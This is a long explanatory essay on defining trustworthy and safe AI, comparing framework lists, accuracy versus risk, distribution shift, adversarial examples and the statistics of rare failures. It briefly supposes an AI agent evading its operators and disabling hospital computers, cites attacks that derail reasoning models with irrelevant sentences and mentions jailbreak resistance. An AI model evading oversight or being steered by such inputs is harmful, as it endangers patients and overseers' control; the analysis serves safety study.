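"Trustworthy AI" covers all these properties and several more, and most definitions of it are lists. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set seven requirements for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. NIST's framework lists seven characteristics. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing took six properties that researchers already expected of trustworthy computers, such as reliability, privacy and usability, and added seven for AI, along with "others, yet to be identified".

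| Property | European Commission | NIST | Wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Part of "valid and reliable" | Separate property |
| Safety | Shares a requirement with robustness | Separate characteristic | Separate property |
| Security | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Paired with resilience | Separate property |
| Privacy | Paired with data governance | Separate characteristic | Separate property |
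| Fairness | Grouped with diversity and non-discrimination | Separate characteristic | Separate property |
| Transparency | Includes explanations | Paired with accountability; explanations come separately | Separate from explanations |
| Accountability | Separate requirement | Paired with transparency | Separate property |
| Human oversight | Separate requirement | No separate characteristic | No separate property |
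| Benefit to society and the environment | Separate requirement | No separate characteristic | No separate property; asks whether people collect data and use results ethically |

All three lists include safety as one item among many, so a system can be safe and still not be trustworthy. A recruitment program that discriminates against women may never injure anyone, but it would fail the fairness requirement in all three lists.

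The lists don't specify how much of one property an organisation may give up for another. NIST warns that techniques for protecting privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce, which can in turn affect fairness. In NIST's view, analysis can reveal such a trade-off, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. Conflicts can also arise within a single property, as Wing points out that researchers have proposed many reasonable definitions of fairness and that some of them are incompatible.

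Governments also change the lists. NIST is revising its framework, and the White House has instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The agency has not yet published the new version, which could keep "fair" as a characteristic but contain less about what fairness requires.

### Trust and what merits it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever deserves that attitude. One often exists without the other. A patient may trust a chatbot because it writes fluently, even though its advice is bad, while another patient may ignore a chatbot that gives good advice. A developer who only wants to increase trust could make the chatbot sound more confident without improving its advice.

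It is less clear whether software can be trustworthy at all. Most philosophers think trust involves more than reliance, though they disagree about what else it requires. Annette Baier's influential answer was that we rely on the other person's goodwill, which is why a friend can betray us but a broken alarm clock only disappoints us. *In AI We Trust* argues on similar grounds that AI can't be trustworthy, because it has no emotions and can't bear responsibility for its actions. AI does satisfy what the paper calls the rational account of trust, but the paper regards this as an account of mere reliance. It also warns that calling AI "trustworthy" makes machines look like people and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them.

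Defenders of the term could appeal to what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views. On these views, to trust someone is to rely on them because the risk seems low, whatever their motives. A well-tested program might then qualify, although even these views involve a willingness to act, which is odd to ascribe to software. Critics reply that these views don't distinguish trust from reliance. *In AI We Trust* makes the same complaint, so the appeal will convince only people who already think the distinction unimportant.

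It seems better to concede that software can't betray anyone and to direct the trust at people instead. A company can betray patients by hiding its chatbot's known failures. This answers the worry about responsibility and explains why accountability appears on all three lists. Engineers who call a system trustworthy can simply mean that it merits reliance, and none of the lists requires a machine to have goodwill.

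The word "trustworthy" can still mislead the public. We say that we trust reliable things, but we often use "trust" to mean a relationship in which each side has the other's interests at heart (Prindle Institute, 2024). Advertising a chatbot as "trustworthy" can suggest that relationship when the company only has evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

Trust is also in some tension with the guarantees that researchers want to provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we would not need to trust people if something guaranteed that they would do what we rely on them to do, and that the more closely we monitor and constrain them, the less we trust them. By the same reasoning, a proof that a car will brake in time would reduce the passengers' need to trust the car, although they would still have to trust the engineers who chose the assumptions behind the proof.

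### Four hard cases

A claim that a robot is safe is incomplete unless it specifies where the robot is used and by whom. *Science of Safe AI* compares a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that does so in the home of a person who needs assistance. Suppose the robot spills water on one trip in a thousand in either place. In the laboratory, where staff wear suitable shoes and mop up at once, perhaps one spill in 10,000 injures somebody. In the home, it might be one in 100. An injury is then a hundred times as likely on each trip in the home, and a fall will probably do a frail person more harm. Such differences are common because, as ISO/IEC explain, employers can train their workers and require protective equipment, which is often impossible in a household.

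A delivery robot that stops whenever it is uncertain might stop in front of an ambulance. This would be safe if its designers defined safety as never colliding with anything, but the patient in the ambulance may die, and under the engineers' definition of risk, that death counts like any other. ISO/IEC warn designers against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one, and the workshop's participants feared that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make systems overly cautious and so less safe. A better specification would require the robot to avoid collisions and to reach a place where it blocks nobody, say within ten seconds. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid requirement. It is harder to prove that the robot meets this requirement, because standing still no longer satisfies it.

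According to *Science of Safe AI*, a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reason should count as unsafe. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray by recognising a mark that only the intensive-care scanner prints on its images. The patient gets the right treatment, but the model will misdiagnose later patients if another ward buys the same scanner. Under the engineers' definition, the wrong reason is evidence of a high risk but does not by itself make the system unsafe. The risk might even be tolerable in a hospital that could make sure the mark never appeared elsewhere. Doctors can seldom be sure of that, so the workshop's rule is a sensible warning for them, but it is too strict as a definition.

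People may also fear a system that seldom hurts anyone. Fear changes the risk only if it changes what people do. A nervous passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car can cause a crash, and designers have to allow for that as predictable behaviour. Fear can also affect how much risk is tolerable, since that depends on a society's values, and a society may decide to accept less risk from machines than from human drivers. If a company calmed the public with a reassuring voice but didn't improve the brakes, the car would be no safer by the engineers' definition, and people might rely on it too much.

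### How much "safety" should cover

The National Academies committee defined safety only in terms of physical harm to people, property and the environment. It acknowledged that the public debate about "AI safety" also includes privacy, fairness, economic inequality and other ethical concerns, and that these may deserve urgent attention, but left them out of its study. It also chose not to focus on chatbots, although it accepted that they can cause harm.

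This narrow meaning is useful because engineers can count injuries, compare designs, hold a manufacturer to a threshold, and draw on decades of experience with aircraft and reactors. If every defect of an AI system were a safety problem, engineers would have to prioritize between a biased advertisement and a failed brake without a common unit to compare them.

Limiting safety to physical injury leaves out serious harms. A program that unfairly denies people jobs injures nobody physically. A chatbot that worsens someone's delusions may not either, though this would count as harm under ISO/IEC's definition, which includes damage to health in general. The committee's focus also excluded medical chatbots because they don't control physical parts such as brakes or motors, even though they can contribute to a death just as a faulty camera can.

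Deception and loss of human control can fit the narrow meaning because both can be hazards, that is, sources of harm, even if one doesn't count them as harms in themselves. An AI agent that evades its operators and disables a hospital's computers puts patients in physical danger. However, the engineers' method lacks a reliable value for p here. Airlines can estimate the frequency of crashes from millions of flights, but nobody has such a record for the permanent loss of control over an advanced AI system, so an estimate of the risk would multiply an enormous severity by a guessed probability.

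The broader meaning includes these cases, and official bodies increasingly use it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on what the agency calls "super intelligence" systems, as well as harm from their misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. RVS's glossary defines harm to include any loss that regulators or stakeholders consider harmful, so safety engineers could use the broader meaning and keep their method. But they would then need a unit of severity for each kind of loss, and a threshold that people with different politics could accept. Few people would dispute that a broken leg is worse than a bruise, but no safety engineer can say how many unfair rejections equal a broken leg.

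Naming the harm can avoid much of the dispute. ISO/IEC advise standards writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to write "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". A developer who followed this advice would claim, for instance, that a medical chatbot sends people with stroke symptoms to emergency care, instead of calling it safe. Others could then test that claim.

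## Why high accuracy does not establish safety

High accuracy does not establish that a model is safe, but developers may treat it as a sign of safety because they usually have an accuracy figure long before they have good evidence about the harm the model might do. The best computer vision algorithm cited by the National Academies classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, so its error rate is 3.0%. A safety-critical system commonly has to keep its error rate to one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone.

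### Comparing 97% with one in a billion

The 97.0% figure comes from a lenient measure. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. When only the top guess counted, the same model scored 84.3%, which means it mislabeled about one image in six. The lower figure is more relevant because a car has to act on one reading of the scene. Later models have passed 90% on a single guess, but that is still far from one error in a billion.

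In aviation, the one-in-a-billion figure is per flight hour, not per image. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, each "catastrophic failure condition" should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Such a condition normally means the loss of the aircraft and several deaths. For a failure that would kill or seriously injure only a few people, 10⁻⁷ is enough.

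The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA doesn't treat this figure as a target for accident rates, and it doesn't accept meeting the figure as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe. Under that rule, an aircraft's survival could not depend on one camera even if the camera met the figure.

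To compare the two figures, we have to convert errors per image into errors per hour. A car's camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate produces 3,240 wrong labels an hour. Most of them do no harm. For example, the network may label a lorry as a bus, or miss a pedestrian in one image and detect her in the next.

Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 3% of images, and the car hits her only if the network misses her in 15 images in a row, which takes half a second. If the errors were independent, the probability of hitting her would be 0.03¹⁵, or about 10⁻²³. But consecutive images of the same person are almost identical, so a network that misses her once will probably miss her again. In the extreme case, it misses a person in all 15 images or in none, and the car hits 3% of the people in its path. The accuracy per image is 97% in both cases. The National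 Academies' contrast is therefore a good reason to support the camera with other parts of the car, such as radar, but engineers can't use it to work out how much support the camera needs.

### Averages, risks and worst cases

Accuracy would differ from safety even if developers could measure it perfectly. Let f be a model, x an input and y the correct output, and let D be the distribution from which the cases come. Accuracy is

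A(f) = Pr[f(x) = y], with (x, y) drawn from D

Developers estimate A(f) on a test set, where every error counts the same. If 1% of images contain a pedestrian, a program that always answers "no pedestrian" is 99% accurate.

Risk weights each case by the harm that follows:

R(f) = Σₓ p(x) h(f, x)

Here p(x) is the probability of encountering input x, and h(f, x) is the harm that the model's output causes there. This is the engineers' formula for risk, with single inputs as the events. Worst-case harm leaves out probability altogether:

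W(f) = max h(f, x), over all x in a chosen set X

A more accurate model can be less safe, as three hypothetical models for self-driving cars show. Model A makes few mistakes, but each one is a failure to detect a pedestrian. Model B makes more mistakes, but they only cause the car to slow down for shadows. Model C almost never fails, but when it does, it drives the car into a crowd.

| Model | Errors | Harm per error | Accuracy | Expected harm per case | Worst case |
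|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 100 | 99% | 1.0 | 100 |
| B | 3 in 100 | 1 | 97% | 0.03 | 1 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.999% | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but has 33 times the expected harm. Model C has the highest accuracy and the lowest expected harm of the three, but also the most harmful worst case, so a regulator who gives extra weight to disasters might still choose Model B.

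Ordinary training tends to produce models like A. It minimises the average loss, so it reduces errors on common cases even when that means more errors on rare ones, as the National Academies point out. Engineers can counter this with cost-sensitive learning, in which an overlooked pedestrian adds, say, 100 times as much to the loss as a false alarm. They then have to decide how bad each error is, a decision they can avoid when they use a plain accuracy score.

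Worst-case harm over all possible inputs is of little use, since for almost any model some input will bring about the worst failure the system allows. Researchers therefore choose a small set X, such as all slightly altered versions of one image. The National Academies propose something in between. Engineers would divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto a motorway, and estimate the severity of the possible harm in each. They would then train the model until its risk is tolerable for every mixture of scenarios in some range Q:

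max Σₛ qₛrₛ ≤ tolerable risk, over all mixtures q in Q

Here rₛ is the risk in scenario s, and qₛ is how often that scenario occurs. If Q contains every possible mixture, the maximum is the risk in the worst scenario, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. The car would have to be safe enough even if it drove only in snowstorms. A model that meets this requirement may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, so the committee also suggests methods that adapt to conditions or switch between models. Most safety-critical applications have no public data sets for testing these approaches.

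### Distribution shift

An accuracy score measures how a model performs on the distribution its test cases came from, but the model is usually used on a different one. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right 99% of the time by day and 80% at night, and 95% of its test images show daylight. Its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 98%. In winter, when half the driving happens after dark, its accuracy falls to 89.5%, even though the detector is the same and no single image has become harder.

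The National Academies give a medical example of distribution shift, in which a hospital that treats military veterans may adopt an imaging model from a university hospital with very different patients. Shift can also occur because the training data left out some of the conditions in which the system operates or came from a simulator. The National Academies also describe a drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it.

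Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested image classifiers on new data while trying hard to avoid any shift from the original data. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the website that supplied the originals, using only pictures from about the same years. As in the original project, online workers picked out the images that belonged to each category. When the researchers ran a decade of published models on the new set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, so its error rate rose by more than half.

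Chance can't explain the drop in accuracy, because a sample of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one percentage point. Overfitting to the old test set, which other teams had used for years to tune their models, doesn't seem to explain it either. If it did, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

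The remaining possible cause was the images themselves. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool. All the sets had correct labels, but they differed in how readily the workers had recognised the category. Compared with the original test, the models scored on average 2 percentage points higher on the most recognisable images and 12 points lower on the set that best matched the original.

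Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, that the new test set matched the old one less closely than it had seemed to. Only a few workers had seen each image, and the resulting noise made the new set harder than intended. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained, so the models had not simply memorised the old test. The result is still a concern for accuracy scores, because a difference in difficulty that careful researchers had tried to exclude was worth about eight points, and a car maker has much less control over what its cameras will see.

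### Shortcut learning

A model that recognises a scanner's mark instead of pneumonia has learned a shortcut, a pattern that holds in its data but has nothing to do with the task. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers showed that networks could identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly. A network could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising the hospital, without using signs of disease in the lungs.

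Researchers measured performance by the probability that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing yields 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone yielded 0.86. A network trained on X-rays from two hospitals reached 0.93 on new patients from those hospitals, but only 0.82 on patients from a third institution, Indiana University.

The lower score in Indiana doesn't prove that the network used the shortcut, because the patients and equipment there differed too. But in another experiment, Zech and colleagues made pneumonia ten times as common in one source of training images as in another. The networks then did better on patients from the same sources but no better in Indiana, as you would expect if they had learned to tell the sources apart.

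A held-out test set does not expose the shortcut if developers split their images at random, because the test set then contains the same hospitals in the same proportions and the shortcut works there too. Engineers can change the background of an image, for instance by replacing snow with grass, and see whether the answer changes, but they must first suspect that the background matters. Other methods are designed to learn only causal relationships, though the National Academies note that these often need data from controlled interventions, which may be hard to obtain in safety-critical settings.

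### Underspecification

Even without an obvious shortcut, the training data may not determine which model is learned. For example, suppose a model takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In all the data, the two readings are equal and the right answer is their shared value. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then fits the data perfectly, and tests on similar data cannot distinguish between the resulting models. If the second sensor later breaks and reads zero, the model with w₁ = 1 is still right, but the model with w₁ = 0 always outputs zero.

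For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues trained 50 image networks on ImageNet using the same method. They changed only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found similar variation in medical models, including one for eye scans when the scans came from an unfamiliar type of camera.

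When a company updates a model, evidence that the old model works well in fog doesn't automatically carry over to the new one, even if the company trained both in the same way and they got the same test score. The company has to repeat the fog tests, and it can test only for conditions it has thought of.

### Sensitivity to tiny changes

Image networks can also fail on images that look the same to a person as ones they classify correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy made a change to a photograph of a panda that was too small for a person to see. The network, which had classified the original as a panda with 58% confidence, classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

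Their explanation starts from a linear model, whose score is the sum Σwᵢxᵢ over all pixel values. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the most effective choice is to raise it where wᵢ is positive and lower it where wᵢ is negative. The score then rises by

ε Σ|wᵢ|

which grows in proportion to the number of pixel values n. If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel out and the effect grows only like √n. A small colour image has about 150,000 values, so with weights of similar size a chosen change is nearly 400 times as powerful as a random one. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

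Ordinary testing misses the errors that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can cause, because camera noise is random and will almost never produce the worst pattern by accident. These changes barely affect average accuracy or, when there is no attacker, expected harm, but they can completely change worst-case harm. Attackers don't need access to the image file. The National Academies describe a 2018 experiment in which stickers on stop signs made a model read them as speed limit signs.

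Training a network to resist such attacks may not help it cope with unfamiliar scenes, so protection against attackers and protection against conditions like bad weather may need separate work. Recht and colleagues tested one network trained to resist attacks on new images in the style of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. Its accuracy fell about as much as one would expect of any network with the same original score, though one network isn't much evidence.

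### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Networks trained to withstand small changes to images have usually been less accurate on unaltered ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and proves it for a simple constructed case.

The task is to predict y, which is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is only 0.03, so each one is almost useless alone. But their average has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches y 99.9% of the time.

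An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy, and their average then predicts the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly moves, so a model that uses it alone remains 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any model with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task is at most 19% accurate under attack.

Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images aren't like this. They measured how close images from different categories come to each other in several standard data sets. In CIFAR-10, any two such images differ by at least about 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas researchers typically allow an attacker changes of up to 0.03. An altered image of a cat is therefore closer to the original than to any image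 of a dog. A classifier that assigns each image to the category of its nearest neighbour in the data would be perfectly accurate on those images and perfectly robust to such changes.

Tsipras and colleagues showed that some tasks force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and Yang and colleagues showed that common image data sets don't. But the nearest-neighbour classifier does badly on new photographs, and the proof that a good classifier exists doesn't show how to find one that generalises. Yang and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to current training methods, and found that a standard technique against overfitting reduced it. The loss is thus a practical problem that better methods might remove, at least for common image data sets. Until then, engineers may have good reason to accept it. Giving up two points of accuracy to get from model A to model B would be worthwhile,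 provided that robustness removes the dangerous errors and not just the ones an attacker could cause.

### Whether better models close the gap

Most of these experiments are old, and models have improved a great deal since. Recht and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on new ImageNet images was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, so gains on the old test came with slightly larger gains on the new one. But if this trend continued, a model with a perfect score on the old test would still get only about 91% on the new one.

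A model trained on broader data did better than the line predicts. Alec Radford, Jong Wook Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Without any training on ImageNet's labelled examples, CLIP matched an older network's 76% accuracy on the original test. On Recht and colleagues' images, CLIP got 70% and the older network got 64%. On sketches, CLIP got 60% and the older network got 25%. Foundation models can thus considerably reduce the accuracy lost to distribution shift, although CLIP still lost six points on photographs that resembled the original test.

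Resistance to deliberate attack has improved more slowly. According to the National Academies, networks have not scored much above 70% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark. Brian Bartoldson, James Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy slowly, levelling off near 90%. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, partly because some of the images no longer matched their labels. A perfect score may therefore be the wrong goal, but the best networks still scored well below people.

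Language models have similar weaknesses. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) describes an automated search for irrelevant sentences that make a model more likely to answer a maths problem wrongly when added after it. One example is a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Sentences found using a weaker model made DeepSeek R1, then a strong reasoning model, more than four times as likely to answer wrongly.

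Suhana Bedi, Yixing Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take shortcuts on medical exam questions. In 68 multiple-choice questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that relies on recognising familiar answers should do worse on the changed questions than one that works out the diagnosis. Accuracy fell by about 9 points for DeepSeek R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason step by step before answering. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better on both tests. But the tests exposed weaknesses in models that already had high scores on ordinary questions, and we can't tell from a new model's high score which rewordings will cause it to make mistakes.

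*Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared safety benchmark results with general ability across dozens of language models. The researchers combined each model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with it. For many benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was strong, and results also rose with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

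Other safety properties didn't improve as models became more capable. Resistance to prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards had little to do with capability, and more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Improving capability may therefore make models safer in some respects without any special effort, while leaving them no safer, or less safe, in others.

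The researchers would reserve the term "AI safety research" for goals that can be separated from general progress in capabilities. This restriction, like NSF's rule against projects that mainly raise accuracy, makes sense for a funder, who shouldn't pay for what companies will do anyway. But it would be too narrow as a definition of safety. A medical chatbot that knows more medicine will probably harm fewer patients, and they benefit just as much if the improvement came from a larger model. A developer who claims credit for safety work, however, should compare the new model with others of similar ability, since a comparison with its weaker predecessor can't separate the effect of the safety work from the effect of greater general ability.

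## What testing can show about rare failures

A developer who can't infer safety from accuracy could run the system for a long time and record how often it harms someone. This works for failures that happen fairly often, but measuring the rate of a failure that may occur once in a billion hours takes longer than anyone can wait.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without a failure, and that it has the same probability p of failing in every trial. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, the record would be an extraordinary stroke of luck, so statisticians rule out every value of p that gives it less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

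(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A pedestrian detector that makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images could still get about 3 in 10,000 wrong. A single failure in the n tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

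An hour of operation can also serve as a trial. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years for one machine. Ten thousand machines running day and night would need 34 years.

Two papers made this problem well known among software engineers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained the reason for such a target. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.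 That implies roughly 100 million flying hours, so the test would run for thirty times as many hours as the fleet would fly.

Littlewood and Strigini also derived a rule of thumb. If engineers know nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000.

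Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't remove this limit. Testers find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to appear, and fixing each one reduces the failure rate less. For one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In a separate set of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

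### Miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its maker would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

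Proof by driving now seems less out of reach than these figures once suggested, because Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has thousands of times more experience than a small test fleet gathers in a week, and it publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85% less frequent than for human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent.

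Waymo has since applied the peer-reviewed method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, using police-reported crashes and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure for human drivers because about a third of injury crashes go unreported.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
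|---|---|---|
| With any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With an injured cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |

Even in the last row, the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the true average for this distance were 8.8 such crashes, Waymo would have three or fewer only about 2.5% of the time, and 8.8 is still 85% below the human figure.

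Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In their preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' driverless and supervised cars. They discarded the 78% that they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

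The study also shows that rarer outcomes take longer to measure. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate was based on three crashes, and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger data set, which counts only injured cyclists, now shows a clear reduction.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's fatality rate reliably with that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in their 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's true rate could have been almost three times the human rate. At the same human rate, drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's headline figures for that distance combine deaths with serious injuries and include three such crashes. Even if all three were fatal, a fleet exactly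 as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the streets they use, and probably far fewer serious ones, but do not show how much they reduce deaths.

The comparison has other limits. Nearly half the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The results also don't transfer to snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities, or to companies that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than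 people do.

### When the arithmetic doesn't apply

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the test conditions match the conditions in which the system is used, and that the system stays the same. AI developers often can't rely on any of these assumptions.

A failure in one trial often makes failure in the next more likely. This happens in tests of language models when researchers generate thousands of prompts from a few templates. If 10,000 prompts come from 50 templates and the model treats all versions of a template alike, the researchers have only 50 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is about 6%, not 0.03%. Copies of a model in use also share the same weaknesses, so an odd phrase that spreads on social media could trigger the same bad answer in a million conversations on the same day.

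The bound also covers only situations like those in the test. Suppose 1% of a medical chatbot's users write in a mixture of two languages, the test contains no such messages, and the chatbot always fails on them. It could pass a million tests and still fail one user in a hundred. Littlewood and Strigini observed that even an ordinary program's reliability depends on where it is used. The same operating system, for example, fails much more often at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Distribution shift makes this even harder for a learned model.

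Frequent updates are the biggest obstacle to measuring rare failures. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found three versions of Waymo's software named in crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, and estimated that the cars drove about 116 million miles in that time. If the versions shared those miles equally, each drove about 39 million, less than the distance in which human drivers have one fatal crash. Engineers who count only the current version's miles cannot collect enough to measure its death rate. If they combine the miles of all versions, they have to assume that no update made the car more dangerous.

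That assumption may be reasonable for a company that tests each update carefully and sees its crash rate stay low. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that the only direct way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Developers replace language models every few months, often after retraining that changes all the weights at once, and each new model starts with no record of running without failure.

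### Prior evidence, simulation and directed search

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine those prior beliefs with the test results, so a short test can sometimes support a strong conclusion. But the prior beliefs are hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who wants a program to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The test adds so little evidence that this person must almost believe the program is that reliable before testing it.

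A company's good record can justify some of that belief, but less than one might hope. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

Expert judgment runs into a similar problem. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that such judgment will always play a part, because claims about safety are rarely certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the other 1% of the expert's belief falls on a system that always fails, so the probability of failure on the next use could be as high as

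0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

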